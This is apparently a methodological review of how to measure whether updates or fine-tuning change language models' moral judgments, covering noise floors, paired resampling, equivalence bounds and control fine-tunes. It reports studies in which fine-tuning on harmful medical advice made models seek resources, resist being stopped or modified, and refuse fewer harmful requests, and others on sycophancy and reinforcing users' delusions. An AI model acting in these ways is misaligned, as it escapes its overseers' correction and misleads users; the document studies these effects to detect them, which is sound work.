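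On a less charitable reading, a model has a set of unrelated moral tendencies. It might favour kindness in questions about presents, favour strict rules in questions about medicine, and refuse certain requests no matter what is at stake. Each tendency could still be stable. "The framework changed" would then be shorthand for a list of findings. For example, the new version might be more lenient about comforting lies to relatives but no different about lies told for profit. The tester would have to check each item separately, since they could not infer one from another.

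A sceptic would say that the prompt largely produces the answer. The model continues whatever line of thought the wording suggests, as Llama seems to have done in two of its three library answers, and as models may do when a Reddit story's narrator changes. If so, the model has no underlying view for an update to change, and the update only changes which wordings lead to which answers.

The second reading seems to fit recent large models best. Flip rates of 1–9% and predictions that are right 88% of the time both suggest that the verdicts depend substantially on more than the prompt, although the flip rates come from switching on thinking, which is a milder test than a leading question. But Tim's results on refusals and the differences between models' answers in different languages make a single set of weights look unlikely. Evidence from inside the models might help. Huang and colleagues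 could read some information about the theories from the models' internal activations, though that doesn't show that the information influences the verdicts.

The answer need not be the same for all models. The sceptical reading may be right about an 8-billion-parameter model but wrong about a much larger one, and a large model may have firm priorities about honesty but none about how to fund libraries. An update could also change whether a model has a coherent framework. If a company's old version was as predictable as Grok-4 and its new one only as predictable as o4-mini, the new version's priorities might be closer to each other in strength, or they might be less coherent. Either change would be worth reporting.

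### Can an incoherent model's ethics change?

A tester can detect a change in a model's moral judgments even if no coherent framework lies behind them. For example, the tester can measure how often the model approves of a white lie over many prompts, before and after an update. If the judgments are incoherent, the tester needs more prompts to get a reliable figure, and any difference is a shift in the distribution of judgments rather than a change in a framework.

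A model's moral framework may not shift in a single direction after an update. Samway and colleagues compared four open models before and after preference optimization. All four saved the larger group more often afterwards, yet their reasons became more deontological in three cases and more consequentialist in the fourth. If verdicts and reasons came from one set of moral weights, one would expect them to move together. If they are separate tendencies, they need not do so, and the changes in each should be reported separately.

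On the sceptical reading, even the direction in which the verdicts change can depend on which prompts the tester uses. Suppose some people ask about the scarf in a way that stresses the friend's feelings, and others in a way that stresses honesty.

| Approves of the lie | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt stresses feelings | 90% | 70% |
| Prompt stresses honesty | 20% | 50% |
| Average, equal numbers of each | 55% | 60% |
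| Average, four in five stress feelings | 76% | 66% |

On average, the update has made the model more tolerant of white lies if the test uses equal numbers of each prompt, but less tolerant if four in five prompts stress feelings. Both averages are correct, and no further fact about the model's "real" view of white lies would settle which to prefer. The separate figures for each prompt do show that the wording now matters much less, since the gap between them has fallen from 70 points to 20. A tester should therefore choose the mix of prompts before seeing any results, preferably to match what users actually ask, and publish the figures for each kind of prompt along with the average.

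## How large must a difference between two versions be to count as a change?

After fixing the mix of prompts in advance, a tester must still decide how large a difference counts as a change. A model that samples its answers randomly can give different verdicts on the same question even without an update, so counting how often the two versions' verdicts differ can be badly misleading.

### Taking chance out of disagreement

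Let *p* be the probability that the old version approves of a white lie, and *q* the probability that the new version does. Two single verdicts differ if the old version approves and the new one doesn't, which has probability *p*(1 − *q*), or the other way round, which has probability *q*(1 − *p*). The versions therefore disagree with probability

D = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

If the tester asks the old version twice, its two verdicts differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). For the new version it is 2*q*(1 − *q*). The average of the two is the noise floor for this comparison:

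N = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) = p + q − p² − q²

Subtracting the second from the first leaves

D − N = p² − 2pq + q² = (p − q)²

| Approval before (*p*) | Approval after (*q*) | Versions disagree (*D*) | Average self-disagreement (*N*) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 48% | 48% | 0 |
| 60% | 90% | 42% | 33% | 9% |
| 60% | 65% | 47% | 46.75% | 0.25% |

In the first row, the model has not changed, but the versions disagree almost half the time. In the second, the model has become much more approving, but the versions disagree less because the new version is more consistent. Only the excess is larger in the row where the model changed, and its square root in that row, 0.3, is the size of the change.

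Averaged over many dilemmas, the excess also detects changes that cancel out. If approval rises by 30 points on half of the dilemmas and falls by 30 on the other half, the overall approval rate stays the same, but the excess is still 9%. The excess is much less sensitive to small shifts. A five-point shift adds only a quarter of a percentage point to the disagreement (last row of the table), and a tester would need a very large number of answers to notice it. Comparing the approval rates directly works much better for a small shift in one direction. Either way, each version should answer every question at least twice, because otherwise the tester can't estimate how often it disagrees with itself.

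### Testing a model against itself

Kaplan gives the most careful error analysis of this kind for changes in a model's behaviour. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. The fine-tuned copies then answered questions on other subjects. Thirty questions tested whether a model would seek resources or influence beyond what its task needed, 30 tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified, and 35 were harmful requests. Each question in the first two groups came in six paraphrases. A second model labelled each answer as aligned or not, and the score was the percentage of aligned answers. The questions are not moral dilemmas, but most of the error analysis applies to any test that sorts answers into categories.

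The first check is a null test. Every copy answers every question twice, and the tester compares the two runs as if they came from different versions. Since the model is the same, any gap is noise. On the self-interest questions, the two runs typically differed by about three points. Two of 40 such comparisons produced a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero, as expected when 5% of intervals miss the true value. If ten had, the intervals would have been too narrow to trust for real comparisons.

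A null test measures only the noise from conditions that differ between its two runs. When Kaplan ran the unmodified Qwen on different rented servers, its scores varied by up to about three points, as much as the typical gap between repeat runs. The best remedy is to run both versions on the same server. Someone testing a commercial model can't arrange that, but can at least repeat the null test on different days.

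The scoring model accounted for 2–16% of the variability and the randomness of the tested models for most of the rest, so adding questions improves precision more than finding a better scoring model does. The scoring model was consistent, giving the same label 98.5% of the time when it scored the same answers again, but its labels weren't always meaningful because it also labeled replies based on a misreading of the question. Excluding those replies removed about a quarter or more of Llama's data. The main findings still held, but three marginal ones did not.

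### Questions are the unit, not answers

There are some lies that almost any version of a model will approve of and others that almost none will. If the old version happened to be asked about more of the first kind, it would look more lenient. To keep these differences between questions out of the comparison, Kaplan gives both versions the same questions in the same words and subtracts one version's result from the other's on each question.

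The next step is to estimate how much the average difference would vary with a different set of questions. A computer draws 30 questions at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, and includes all six paraphrases of each one drawn. It calculates the average difference between the versions on that set, then repeats the process 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results forms the 95% confidence interval.

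The computer draws questions rather than paraphrases because answers to paraphrases of the same question are not independent evidence. If a model has a firm view about lying to the widow, for example, it will mostly give the same answer to all six wordings of the question. Similarly, asking eight questions thousands of times does not increase the number of questions in the evaluation. In Kaplan's data, the correlation between paraphrases multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. With a threefold increase, 180 paraphrases carry about as much information as 60 unrelated questions, and a tester who treated the paraphrases as independent would report an interval 42% too narrow.

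Even the correct method gives intervals that are somewhat too narrow when there are few questions. Huang's study of yes-no bias resampled 18 dilemmas in much the same way, and a simulation on its data showed that the nominal 95% intervals would contain the true value about 90% of the time on average. An interval that barely excludes zero is therefore weaker evidence of a change than the 95% level implies.

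### The smallest change a test can detect

A standard two-sided test at the 5% level counts a difference as real if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true change were exactly that large, chance would make the test miss it half the time. The smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time is 0.84 standard errors larger, or about 2.8 standard errors.

If both versions answer a single question about a lie 100 times each, and each approves of the lie about 60% of the time, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about seven percentage points. The smallest detectable change is then 19 points. Detecting a five-point change would take about 1,500 answers from each version, and the result would still cover only that one lie.

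Kaplan's figures for the 30 self-interest questions show how much the answer depends on the model.

| | Usual share of aligned answers | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 95% | about 3 points |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 85% | 6.5–8 points |
| Llama | 63% | 8–11 points |

The variance of a yes-or-no answer is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.05 when *p* is 95% and 0.23 when *p* is 63%. This difference explains a good part of the gap between the first row and the last, and the stronger correlation between Llama's paraphrases seems to explain most of the rest. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, halving the detectable change requires four times as many questions. For the two noisier rows, detecting a five-point change would require 50 to 140 questions. For the 35 harmful requests, which had no paraphrases, the smallest detectable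 change was 11 to 23 points.

Under the formula that Huang uses to relate stance to verdicts, a small change in stance is easiest to detect on questions that split the model evenly. Such a change moves the approval rate, *p*, by an amount proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), while the noise is proportional to the square root of *p*(1 − *p*). The ratio of signal to noise is therefore highest when *p* is 50%, and less than half as high when *p* is 95%. Detecting a change on an evenly split dilemma takes a bigger shift in percentage points than on a nearly unanimous one, but a much smaller shift in stance. Kaplan likewise recommends writing questions that don't start a model near the top or bottom of the scale.

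Changes in the rate of rare verdicts are especially hard to detect. Suppose an update raises the share of answers recommending something appalling from 0.4% to 0.9%. By Kaplan's arithmetic, a tester would need about 4,000 independent answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If such answers are bad enough, reading the few that turn up is probably more useful than comparing their rates.

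### Claiming that nothing has changed

A test that detects no change may be too small to detect one. After fine-tuning on data that was 25% harmful, Qwen with reasoning off scored 4.7 points lower on self-interest, and the 95% interval included zero. Reporting "no significant change" would be accurate but misleading, because the 90% interval ran from a fall of 9.2 points to a rise of 0.3.

Kaplan instead reports an equivalence bound, the smallest range centered on zero that contains the whole 90% interval. In this case it is ±9.2 points. For a comparison with Qwen's reasoning on, the interval ran from −2.9 to +0.9, so the bound was ±2.9 points. We can say with some confidence that any change with reasoning on was smaller than three points, although the same copy had changed a great deal with reasoning off. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the claim requires two tests at the 5%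 level, one to rule out a larger increase and one to rule out a larger decrease.

To judge from an equivalence bound whether a model has changed, someone must decide how large a change they can tolerate. Ideally they decide before seeing the data, because someone who has already seen a bound of 4.3 may be tempted to call five points acceptable. Kaplan used five points as a reference when planning the experiments but didn't formally fix it in advance, and calculated the bounds afterwards.

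GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning seemed robust to the wording in Huang's study, but the interval for its susceptibility ran from −0.12 to +0.09. Huang's supplement calls this an unusually informative failure to detect an effect, not proof that there is no effect.

### The control fine-tune

When a developer fine-tunes a model on new moral examples, some of the changes will be unrelated to the examples' content, because almost any further training can disturb a model. To measure this effect, a tester trains a second copy, called a control fine-tune, for the same amount on matched harmless data and compares the two copies.

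Kaplan's control was a copy of the model trained on correct answers to the same 6,000 medical questions. With reasoning on, the unmodified Qwen refused 87% of harmful requests, the control 79% and the copy trained entirely on harmful advice 62%. The harmful-advice copy's refusal rate was 25 points below the unmodified model's, but the control's was also about nine points lower, which leaves 16 points to attribute to the harmful content. The nine-point fall is within the noise of a 35-question test, but on Llama the correct advice alone reduced refusals by 19 points. Kaplan hadn't planned these comparisons with the unmodified model, so they are less secure than the main results, though they fit earlier findings that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

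Suitable control examples for the white-lie model would answer the same users in the same brief, warm style but recommend honesty, as the old model did. Both copies would learn the new style, so its effect would mostly cancel in the comparison. The effect of the yes-saying habit would remain, because one copy would have learned to say "yes" and the other "no". The developer could avoid this by reversing half of the questions in both sets, so that "yes" and "no" are equally common in each.

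A control also can't remove random variation in training. Two copies trained on identical data will differ slightly if training starts from different random settings. Kaplan repeated three of the fine-tunes with different random settings and the results agreed within their intervals, but most of the others were run only once. A small difference between one treated copy and one control might therefore come from this variation rather than the data.

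Outsiders have no experimental control for a new commercial release, so they can show that it gives different advice from the old version, but not which part of its training is responsible.

### One overall score or many

Before the main experiments, Kaplan ran a broader test covering seven kinds of behaviour. The harmful fine-tune lowered the average score by 2.6 points, well within the noise, but it lowered the self-interest score by about 18 points. If seven scores are weighted equally and only one changes, an 18-point fall in that score lowers the average by less than three points, so anyone who looked only at the average would have missed the fall in self-interest. Scores that move in opposite directions, such as up for honesty and down for loyalty, can also cancel in the average.

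Testing each dimension separately raises the chance of a false positive. With seven independent tests at the 5% level, the chance that at least one shows a change when nothing has changed is 1 − 0.95⁷, or 30%. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by seven. A difference then has to exceed 2.69 standard errors instead of 1.96, and the smallest detectable change rises from 2.8 standard errors to about 3.5. Detecting changes as small as before would take roughly 60% more questions in each dimension.

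The main display in Huang's study contains 276 estimates of format effects, and 139 of their intervals exclude zero. Chance alone would produce about 14, so multiple testing cannot explain the result. But under a stricter correction that also ignores very small effects, the number of configurations with at least one effect drops from all 23 to 20. The general finding that format has an effect is therefore secure, but the claim that it holds for every configuration is less so.

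An alternative is to explore first and confirm afterwards. Kaplan picked self-interest and oversight because they had moved most in the preliminary run, then wrote new questions for both. On the new questions, self-interest fell 12 points instead of 18. Some shrinkage is normal, because a dimension that stands out in a small test probably does so partly by chance. A tester who finds a surprising drop in a model's loyalty score should therefore write new loyalty questions before announcing it, and expect a smaller drop.

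### Drift from one release to the next

*The Moving Target* reports that benchmark scores across the four families of open models changed by an average of 8.0 points, up or down, from one generation to the next, compared with 2.2 points in a simulation of no change. The newer generation scored lower in 47.5% of cases. The benchmarks cover truthfulness, fairness and safety, but none consists of moral dilemmas.

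For each benchmark and prompt template, the simulation pools the accuracy of the three generations and then draws random scores for each generation at that shared rate. This describes models that are equally accurate but make unrelated mistakes. Rerunning an unchanged model, however, should give nearly identical scores, because the audit reused the same 200 questions and always took the most likely token. So 2.2 points is probably too high a noise floor for judging whether the newer model behaves differently at all, and the case for change is stronger than it looks. Nobody can confirm this from the paper or calculate how many verdicts reversed, because its authors kept only totals and not the individual answers.

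A large change in a score still needs explaining. Between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, the score on a multiple-choice truthfulness test fell from 51% to 25%. It is hard to believe that the newer model was half as truthful, and trouble with the answer format seems at least as likely an explanation.

In an early study, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large changes on several tasks. According to Kaplan, they also reported how often a version gave a different answer when asked the same question again, with rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. Few later studies have reported such rates.

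### Drift under an unchanged name

Huang sent thousands of identical prompts to three models on two occasions, which amounts to a null test spread over time.

| | Time between runs | Same answer | Change in average stance (scale −1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 weeks | 97.5% | −0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 weeks | 98.8% | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 3–14 days | 85.6% | +0.001 |

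Luna changed its answer about one time in seven, but its average stance didn't move, as you'd expect from ordinary randomness. A model that gives its more common answer 92% of the time will disagree with itself in 15% of pairs of answers. Luna's answers were also no more consistent after three days than after two weeks, although the three-day sample was small. If a new version of Luna disagreed with the old one on 14% of prompts, that wouldn't be evidence of an update, but the same figure would be striking for Sonnet 4.5.

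Huang's tests of Luna also show how to use a noise floor. When Huang changed how the questions were reversed, one measure of Luna's yes-no bias rose by 0.18. But the measure had risen by 0.17 between the two runs on a dilemma whose wording hadn't changed, so Huang didn't treat the 0.18 rise as a clear effect of the new wording.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed between June and August 2026. Huang compared matched prompts run about seven weeks apart, under the same model name and settings. With thinking off, the measured effect of option order roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091, while the gap between reversed questions stayed at −0.273. At the "low" thinking setting, the model thought before answering 59% of the time in June and never in August. It also began to refuse two dilemmas about a vet.

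Huang quotes Anthropic's documentation as saying that the company doesn't update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, but that the software that routes requests, screens them and samples tokens can change. Huang couldn't tell what had changed. The halved order effect comes from only 11 groups of prompts, so its exact size is uncertain, but two larger comparisons also showed a decrease. None of this is evidence that Sonnet 4.6's judgments about any dilemma changed. Still, a tester who always printed the options in one order could have recorded a small shift in its ethics, while one who tracked only the gap between reversed questions would have seen no change.

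*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying change. Over two months, ChatGPT-5 changed in how helpful or harmful it was in long conversations. This change is also harder to assess. The paper finds ChatGPT-5 less likely than GPT-4o to reinforce a user's delusions. It covers more than 1,000 conversation turns, but each turn depends on the ones before it, so the number of independent observations is probably closer to the number of conversations. The study also found that a model behaved differently in the chat app and through the API, the programmers' interface. Someone who tested the old version in the app and the new one through the API could easily mistake that difference for an effect of the update.

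One safeguard is to keep a small set of prompts from the first test and rerun them, word for word and through the same interface, whenever testing resumes. If the new answers differ from the old ones by more than the model's answers usually vary when a prompt is repeated, the old and new results don't belong in the same data set.

### When there is no right answer

Kaplan accepted a question only if no reasonable reviewer would dispute which answer was aligned. Moral dilemmas fail that condition almost by definition, so they have no rate of aligned answers to measure, and a change is not automatically an improvement or a decline. The null test, the pairing and the intervals still work because they require only a count of how often the model approves.

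The tester needs a direction to measure along. Huang's stance scale is purely descriptive: positive numbers favour the greater good and negative numbers favour keeping to the rule. A stance that moves from 0.1 to 0.4 has become more favourable to the greater good, and readers can decide whether that is welcome. Any such axis will miss some changes. For example, a coach who gives a weaker player an undeserved place isn't lying, so his choice doesn't fit on an axis from kindness to honesty. The excess disagreement, (*p* − *q*)², requires no axis, so it is a useful check for changes that nobody thought to look for.

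Hedged answers are also better kept as a third category, separate from approval and disapproval. Kaplan counts a hedge as not aligned, which is reasonable when the right answer is clear. But "it depends on whether she would want to know" may be the best answer to a question about a friend's hopeless novel. If the scorer counts it as disapproval, an update that only makes the model hedge more will look like a turn against white lies. With three categories, the excess disagreement is half the sum of the squared changes in their probabilities. Suppose approval falls from 60% to 40%, hedging rises from 10% to 30%, and disapproval stays at 30%. The excess is (0.2² + 0.2²) / 2, or 4%, and the separate figures show that the model hedges more often but disapproves no more often.

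For harmful requests, evaluators can try to set a limit on change by estimating the damage an extra compliance might do. This is harder for white lies, because people who disagree about whether a lie is acceptable will also disagree about the damage it does. They may still be able to agree on a limit, because a three-point change means that about three in every hundred people who ask will get different advice, whichever advice is better. A company that has promised its customers consistent answers might well choose a limit of about three points. A researcher looking for a change of framework may care less about the size of the shift than about whether it appears wherever kindness conflicts with honesty, and nowhere else.

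## What moves when training sets out to change a model's ethics?

Researchers running a training experiment know what the training was meant to change, so it should be easier for them to tell whether that change happened and what else changed. But a score can still rise just because the model has picked up a phrase or a habit of choosing one kind of option.

### Training a small model to be utilitarian

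An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, tried to give Qwen3-4B, a small open model, one ethical theory at a time. They had Claude Sonnet 4 reason through the 680 disputed dilemmas in MoralChoice as a utilitarian, as a deontologist and as a virtue ethicist, and used the option it chose each time as that theory's label. In one dilemma, a wounded enemy soldier can't fight now but soon will. Reasoning as a utilitarian, Claude chose to kill him, but it refused under the other two theories. An and Du kept the 171 dilemmas on which the three labels weren't all the same, trained the model on 119 of them and tested it on another 50.

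The training used reinforcement learning and scored four answers to each dilemma. An answer gained 3 points for choosing the target theory's option, lost 1 for choosing the other, and lost 3 if the choice was unclear. It also gained 0.3 points for each of the theory's keywords in its reasoning, up to a maximum of 2. A wrong choice could therefore score at most 1 point, always less than a right one, but the keyword bonus still directly rewarded a change of register.

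The test prompt gave the dilemma and two options, A and B, and asked for reasoning and a decision. It did not name an ethical theory, so the model could not score well just by following an instruction to be utilitarian.

| | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Virtue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| After utilitarian training | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| After deontological training | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

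Training on virtue ethics only lowered the virtue score. An and Du suggest that the model already leaned that way.

The 0.964 is easy to misread as a share of answers. For each theory *f*, An and Du calculate *s*, the average probability that the model chooses that theory's option, and then convert the three averages into scores that add up to 1:

score(f) = e^(s_f/τ) / (sum of e^(s/τ) over the three theories)

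The smaller the constant τ, the more the formula exaggerates differences, and An and Du don't report its value. If τ was 0.1, the utilitarian row would fit a model that chose the utilitarian option 80% of the time, the deontological one 38% and the virtue one 42%. (These add up to more than 100% because two theories often favour the same option.) If τ was 0.2, the same row would fit rates of 95%, 10% and 19%. The training had a large effect either way, but we can't tell from the published score how many dilemmas it affected.

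### A framework or a sorting rule?

An and Du make little of their experiment's best feature, which is that the utilitarian and deontological copies serve as controls for each other. Both copies started from the same model and trained on the same dilemmas in the same way. Their scores differ enormously, and apart from random variation between runs, only the labels and keywords can explain the difference, not further training in itself.

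It is less clear what the model learned from the labels. Claude chose the second option, B, in 41.3% of the dilemmas when reasoning as a utilitarian and in 25.1% when reasoning as a deontologist. That 16-point gap must come from the quarter of dilemmas where the two theories gave different answers. By rough arithmetic, the utilitarian label was B and the deontological label A in at least 64% of those. A model that had learned to answer B without reading the dilemma would therefore match the utilitarian label in nearly two-thirds of similar test cases. If τ was 0.1, this habit alone would make its utilitarian score about 600 times its deontological one. An and Du don't report swapping the order of the options, which would have exposed the habit.

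The model may well have learned more than "answer B". For example, it could have learned to choose whichever option breaks a moral rule, since disputed dilemmas tend to offer a forbidden act with good results. That is closer to an ethic, but it is still not utilitarianism. One way to test this is to change the story so that the wounded soldier will never fight again. A utilitarian would then have no reason to kill him, but a model that had only learned to break rules would still choose to kill him.

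The deontological result needs more caution than the utilitarian one. An and Du reported each copy's best score on the test dilemmas at any point in training. The utilitarian copy scored best at the last step, so this selection hardly affects its result. The deontological copy peaked halfway through and then declined, so its score of 0.657 is probably inflated. The deontological copy's utilitarian score also rose slightly, which suggests that training moved it away from the virtue option more than from the utilitarian one.

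So MoralReason shows changed verdicts on new dilemmas of a familiar kind. It doesn't show that the model now weighs outcomes.

### How new does a new case have to be?

An and Du call their test dilemmas "out-of-distribution", but they come from the same collection as the training dilemmas and have the same format. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, give a reason to use test dilemmas that differ more from the training ones. They fine-tuned BERT, an early and very small language model, to name the moral foundation that a situation involves. Kicking a child out of his own birthday party and not telling your mother that you smoke weed are both labelled "authority" in their data, although the two situations have hardly anything else in common.

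BERT did much better on the situations it had trained on than on new ones. When Liu and colleagues raised the number of training examples from 1,000 to 210,000, accuracy on new situations stayed flat on one dataset and rose only slightly on another. On a comparison task, judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, accuracy climbed towards 100%. They conclude that a model gets a new moral situation right only if its training included a similar one, because models learn which texts resemble each other, and this often doesn't match which situations are morally alike.

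They reject the idea that the moral task is simply harder, because BERT reached nearly 100% on its training examples in some versions of it. But a model can also memorise annotators' inconsistent labels, and then no amount of data would bring it close to 100% on new cases. BERT is also a poor guide to current models, and naming a moral foundation is a different task from giving advice.

The effects of training can spread too far or not far enough. In the experiment by Vaugrante and colleagues, training on 800 wrong trivia answers was enough to overturn GPT-4.1's whole questionnaire profile. A tester therefore can't assume either that a change will stay close to the training examples or that it will extend beyond them. For the white-lie model, praising a friend's soup is just a reworded training case. The doctor who reassures the widow is a better test, because that story has little in common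 with the examples about gifts, haircuts and dinners except that a lie spares someone pain.

### Rewarding good arguments

A developer could reward good moral reasoning rather than particular verdicts, and hope that better judgment follows. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tried this with a small version of Google's Gemma 4 in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They extracted dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables*, and kept the 156 in which a logic program confirmed that the character could fulfil either of two duties but not both. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from an assigned ethical theory. It then compared every pair of its own arguments, in both orders, and training favoured the winners.

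The researchers tested the model on the disputed MoralChoice dilemmas, with the options in both orders, and on 1,391 everyday requests for advice from ELEPHANT, a sycophancy benchmark. They also tested the original model with four worked examples in its prompt. They either picked examples that demonstrated the behaviour they wanted or drew them at random from the same benchmark.

| | Original | After training | Original with chosen examples | Original with random examples |
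|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict reversed with option order | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Sided with whoever told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% | 48.8% |
| Accepted the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% | 81.4% |
| Gave indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

After training, changing the order of the options reversed less than half as many verdicts as before. Four arbitrary examples reduced the reversals even further (last column), so a model evidently doesn't need moral training to become less sensitive to option order. The drop after training is therefore probably not a sign that the model formed firmer moral views.

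The improvement also didn't carry over to another task. When the trained model compared two arguments written by people, reversing their order changed its preference in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training. If training had taught the model in general to judge content regardless of presentation, this figure should have fallen too. The model may have only become more decisive about dilemmas, which can hide a format bias without removing it.

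The trained model sided with the narrator about as often as before. ELEPHANT tells each of these conflicts twice, once from each person's point of view, and this measure counts the cases in which the model supported the narrator both times. The trained model could therefore give the same verdict when the options were swapped but a different one when the other person told the story. Its accuracy at choosing the moral of a fable in MORABLES fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, although that test measures comprehension at least as much as ethics.

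Training did change the model's register. The answers used "must" and "should" 24–49% more often, depending on the assigned theory, and "because" less often. Of the stylistic features that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tracked, "must" and "should" had the strongest association with reward. Most features shifted in the same direction under all five theories, and when the model argued as a Kantian, it used fewer Kantian terms than before. The model had learned a commanding style that suits any theory, which a reader could easily mistake for sterner moral views.

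De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict will take the easiest premise available, which is the one the user has supplied. The framing figures fit this explanation, since the models that gave the most direct advice also accepted the user's framing most often. But the researchers haven't tested the explanation, and the figures are unreliable. The same small model or its trained copy scored each model's answers. When a larger Gemma model scored the same answers, it also found that accepted framing rose, from 54.3% before training to 58.6% after, but the two sets of scores agree on little else.

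The study covers one small model, with one run of each version of the training. Two variants of the method, one of which used invented dilemmas instead of literary ones, had the same result, with fewer reversals but no less sycophancy. This is enough to undermine a fall in reversals as evidence that a model's moral judgment has improved. A fall in reversals is even weaker evidence that its moral judgment has changed, since an update can overturn every verdict without making the model less consistent.

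### Values that change by accident

Developers can shift a model's values while trying to teach it something else. Bhatia and colleagues, who followed small models through post-training, measured this with two quantities. At each saved copy of a model, they collected five answers to each of 50 questions on a topic and averaged the probabilities of support, neutrality and opposition. Drift magnitude is the change in one of those averages over a stage of training:

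M = average at the end − average at the start

If support for immigration averages 0.30 at the start and 0.45 at the end, the magnitude *M* is +0.15. Drift time is the fraction of training the average takes to come within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest point. A low drift time normally means that the change came early. But an average that hardly moves is inside that interval almost from the beginning and also gets a low drift time, so drift time is informative only when the magnitude is large.

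Bhatia and colleagues used two datasets for supervised fine-tuning, chat logs and machine-written exercises in following instructions, and neither had a moral purpose. Of the relevant answers, 72% in the chat logs were neutral and 67% in the exercises were supportive, and the models came to lean the same way as the data they were trained on. This is the best argument for a control fine-tune. A developer who mixed some examples about white lies into either dataset would see the model's values move, and might attribute the shift to those examples when the rest of the data had caused it.

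Preference optimization on ordinary data had less effect. To test a stronger signal, the researchers built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. They trained one copy of the model to prefer the supportive answers and another to prefer the opposing ones. Both copies saw exactly the same text with the preferences reversed, so each is a very closely matched control for the other.

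When the preferred answers in training supported immigration, the effect on a small Llama model's own support depended heavily on the algorithm. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, increased support by 53 points. SimPO, a simpler variant, increased it by 15. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a separate model to score answers and penalises moving far from the original model, had no measurable effect, though weakening that penalty allowed larger shifts. When the preferred answers opposed immigration, which the model's answers had rarely done before, even DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition.

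The same examples could have a large effect under a different training algorithm, so a failed attempt to change a model's ethics is weak evidence that the training data carried no moral signal or that the model's framework is hard to change.

### Side effects on other values

An update that makes a model kinder may also make it less honest. In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) set out to measure such side effects using Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory, which sorts human values into ten kinds, such as security, power and benevolence. A model rated actions in a large set of social situations before and after an intervention. Chen and Shen turned the ratings into scores from −1 to 1 for each value, then divided each other value's average change by the size of the change in the target value. If an intervention raises kindness by 0.2 and lowers honesty by 0.1, the side effect on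 honesty is −0.5.

Dividing side effects by the change in the target value makes strong and weak interventions comparable, but the ratio is unreliable when the target barely moves. Chen and Shen trained only one of their four models, Qwen3-4B, and tried to make it value power less. At the end of supervised fine-tuning, the target score had changed by −0.008, slightly in the wrong direction. With a change that small, a trivial shift of 0.02 in another value would count as a side effect of 2.5. Chen and Shen write that supervised fine-tuning achieved a higher gain than DPO with modest side effects, but in their published figures its best gain was 0.029, against 0.125 for DPO.

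Their more interesting idea is to check whether values change together in the same cases, which average scores don't show. Suppose an update makes a model value kindness more and honesty less. If honesty falls mainly in the cases where kindness rises, the update has probably changed how the model trades one for the other, as raising *a*/*b* would in the toy model. If they change in unrelated cases, the update has probably made two separate changes.

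To measure this, Chen and Shen correlate the changes in each pair of values across cases and combine the results into a single score, which mostly falls between 0.09 and 0.16. They conclude that the changes are structured and resemble the organisation of human values. That conclusion seems too strong, because under their formula these scores correspond to a typical correlation of only 0.03 to 0.05 once each value's correlation with itself is excluded. The values therefore appear to have changed almost independently. A null test would be needed to show whether correlations this small differ from chance.

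Most of Chen and Shen's results come from putting examples in the prompt, so they provide little evidence about training. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) studied the two separately. They chose 15 values, from empathy and honesty to deception, and searched existing preference data for pairs in which only one answer expressed a given value. They then used DPO to train small open models to prefer that answer. Each model wrote 6,360 texts on political issues, and another model listed the values expressed in each text. The figures below show how often the target value appeared, averaged over all 15 values.

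| | Neither | Prompt only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, pretrained only | 1.4% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1, chat version | 2.8% | 16.2% | 4.3% | 21.5% |
| OLMo 2, chat version | 2.7% | 53.8% | 3.9% | 56.4% |
| Mistral NeMo, chat version | 2.8% | 42.9% | 4.5% | 48.8% |

The OLMo chat model's expression of the target value rose from 2.7% to 56.4%, and nearly all of that rise came from the sentence in the prompt that asked for the value. Someone who compared only the first and last columns would attribute the whole rise to value training. In the pretrained Llama model, the prompt had no effect by itself and training had a small one, but together they had a far larger effect than either alone, so the training may have mainly taught the model to act on the prompt.

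When Arora and colleagues induced models to express one value, related values changed too. Models that expressed more justice also expressed more fairness, and honesty increased along with transparency. Some of this may be an artefact of labelling, because the same sentence can be labelled "justice" or "fairness". Labelling less easily explains the changes in how models responded to harmful requests. Models induced to express empathy, honesty or respect for the law refused more of these requests, while those induced to express creativity refused fewer and complied even more readily than those induced to express violence or deception. Inducing any of the 15 values also made the models more validating towards users. The study measured the prompt and the training combined, so its results don't show how much of these effects would remain without the prompt.

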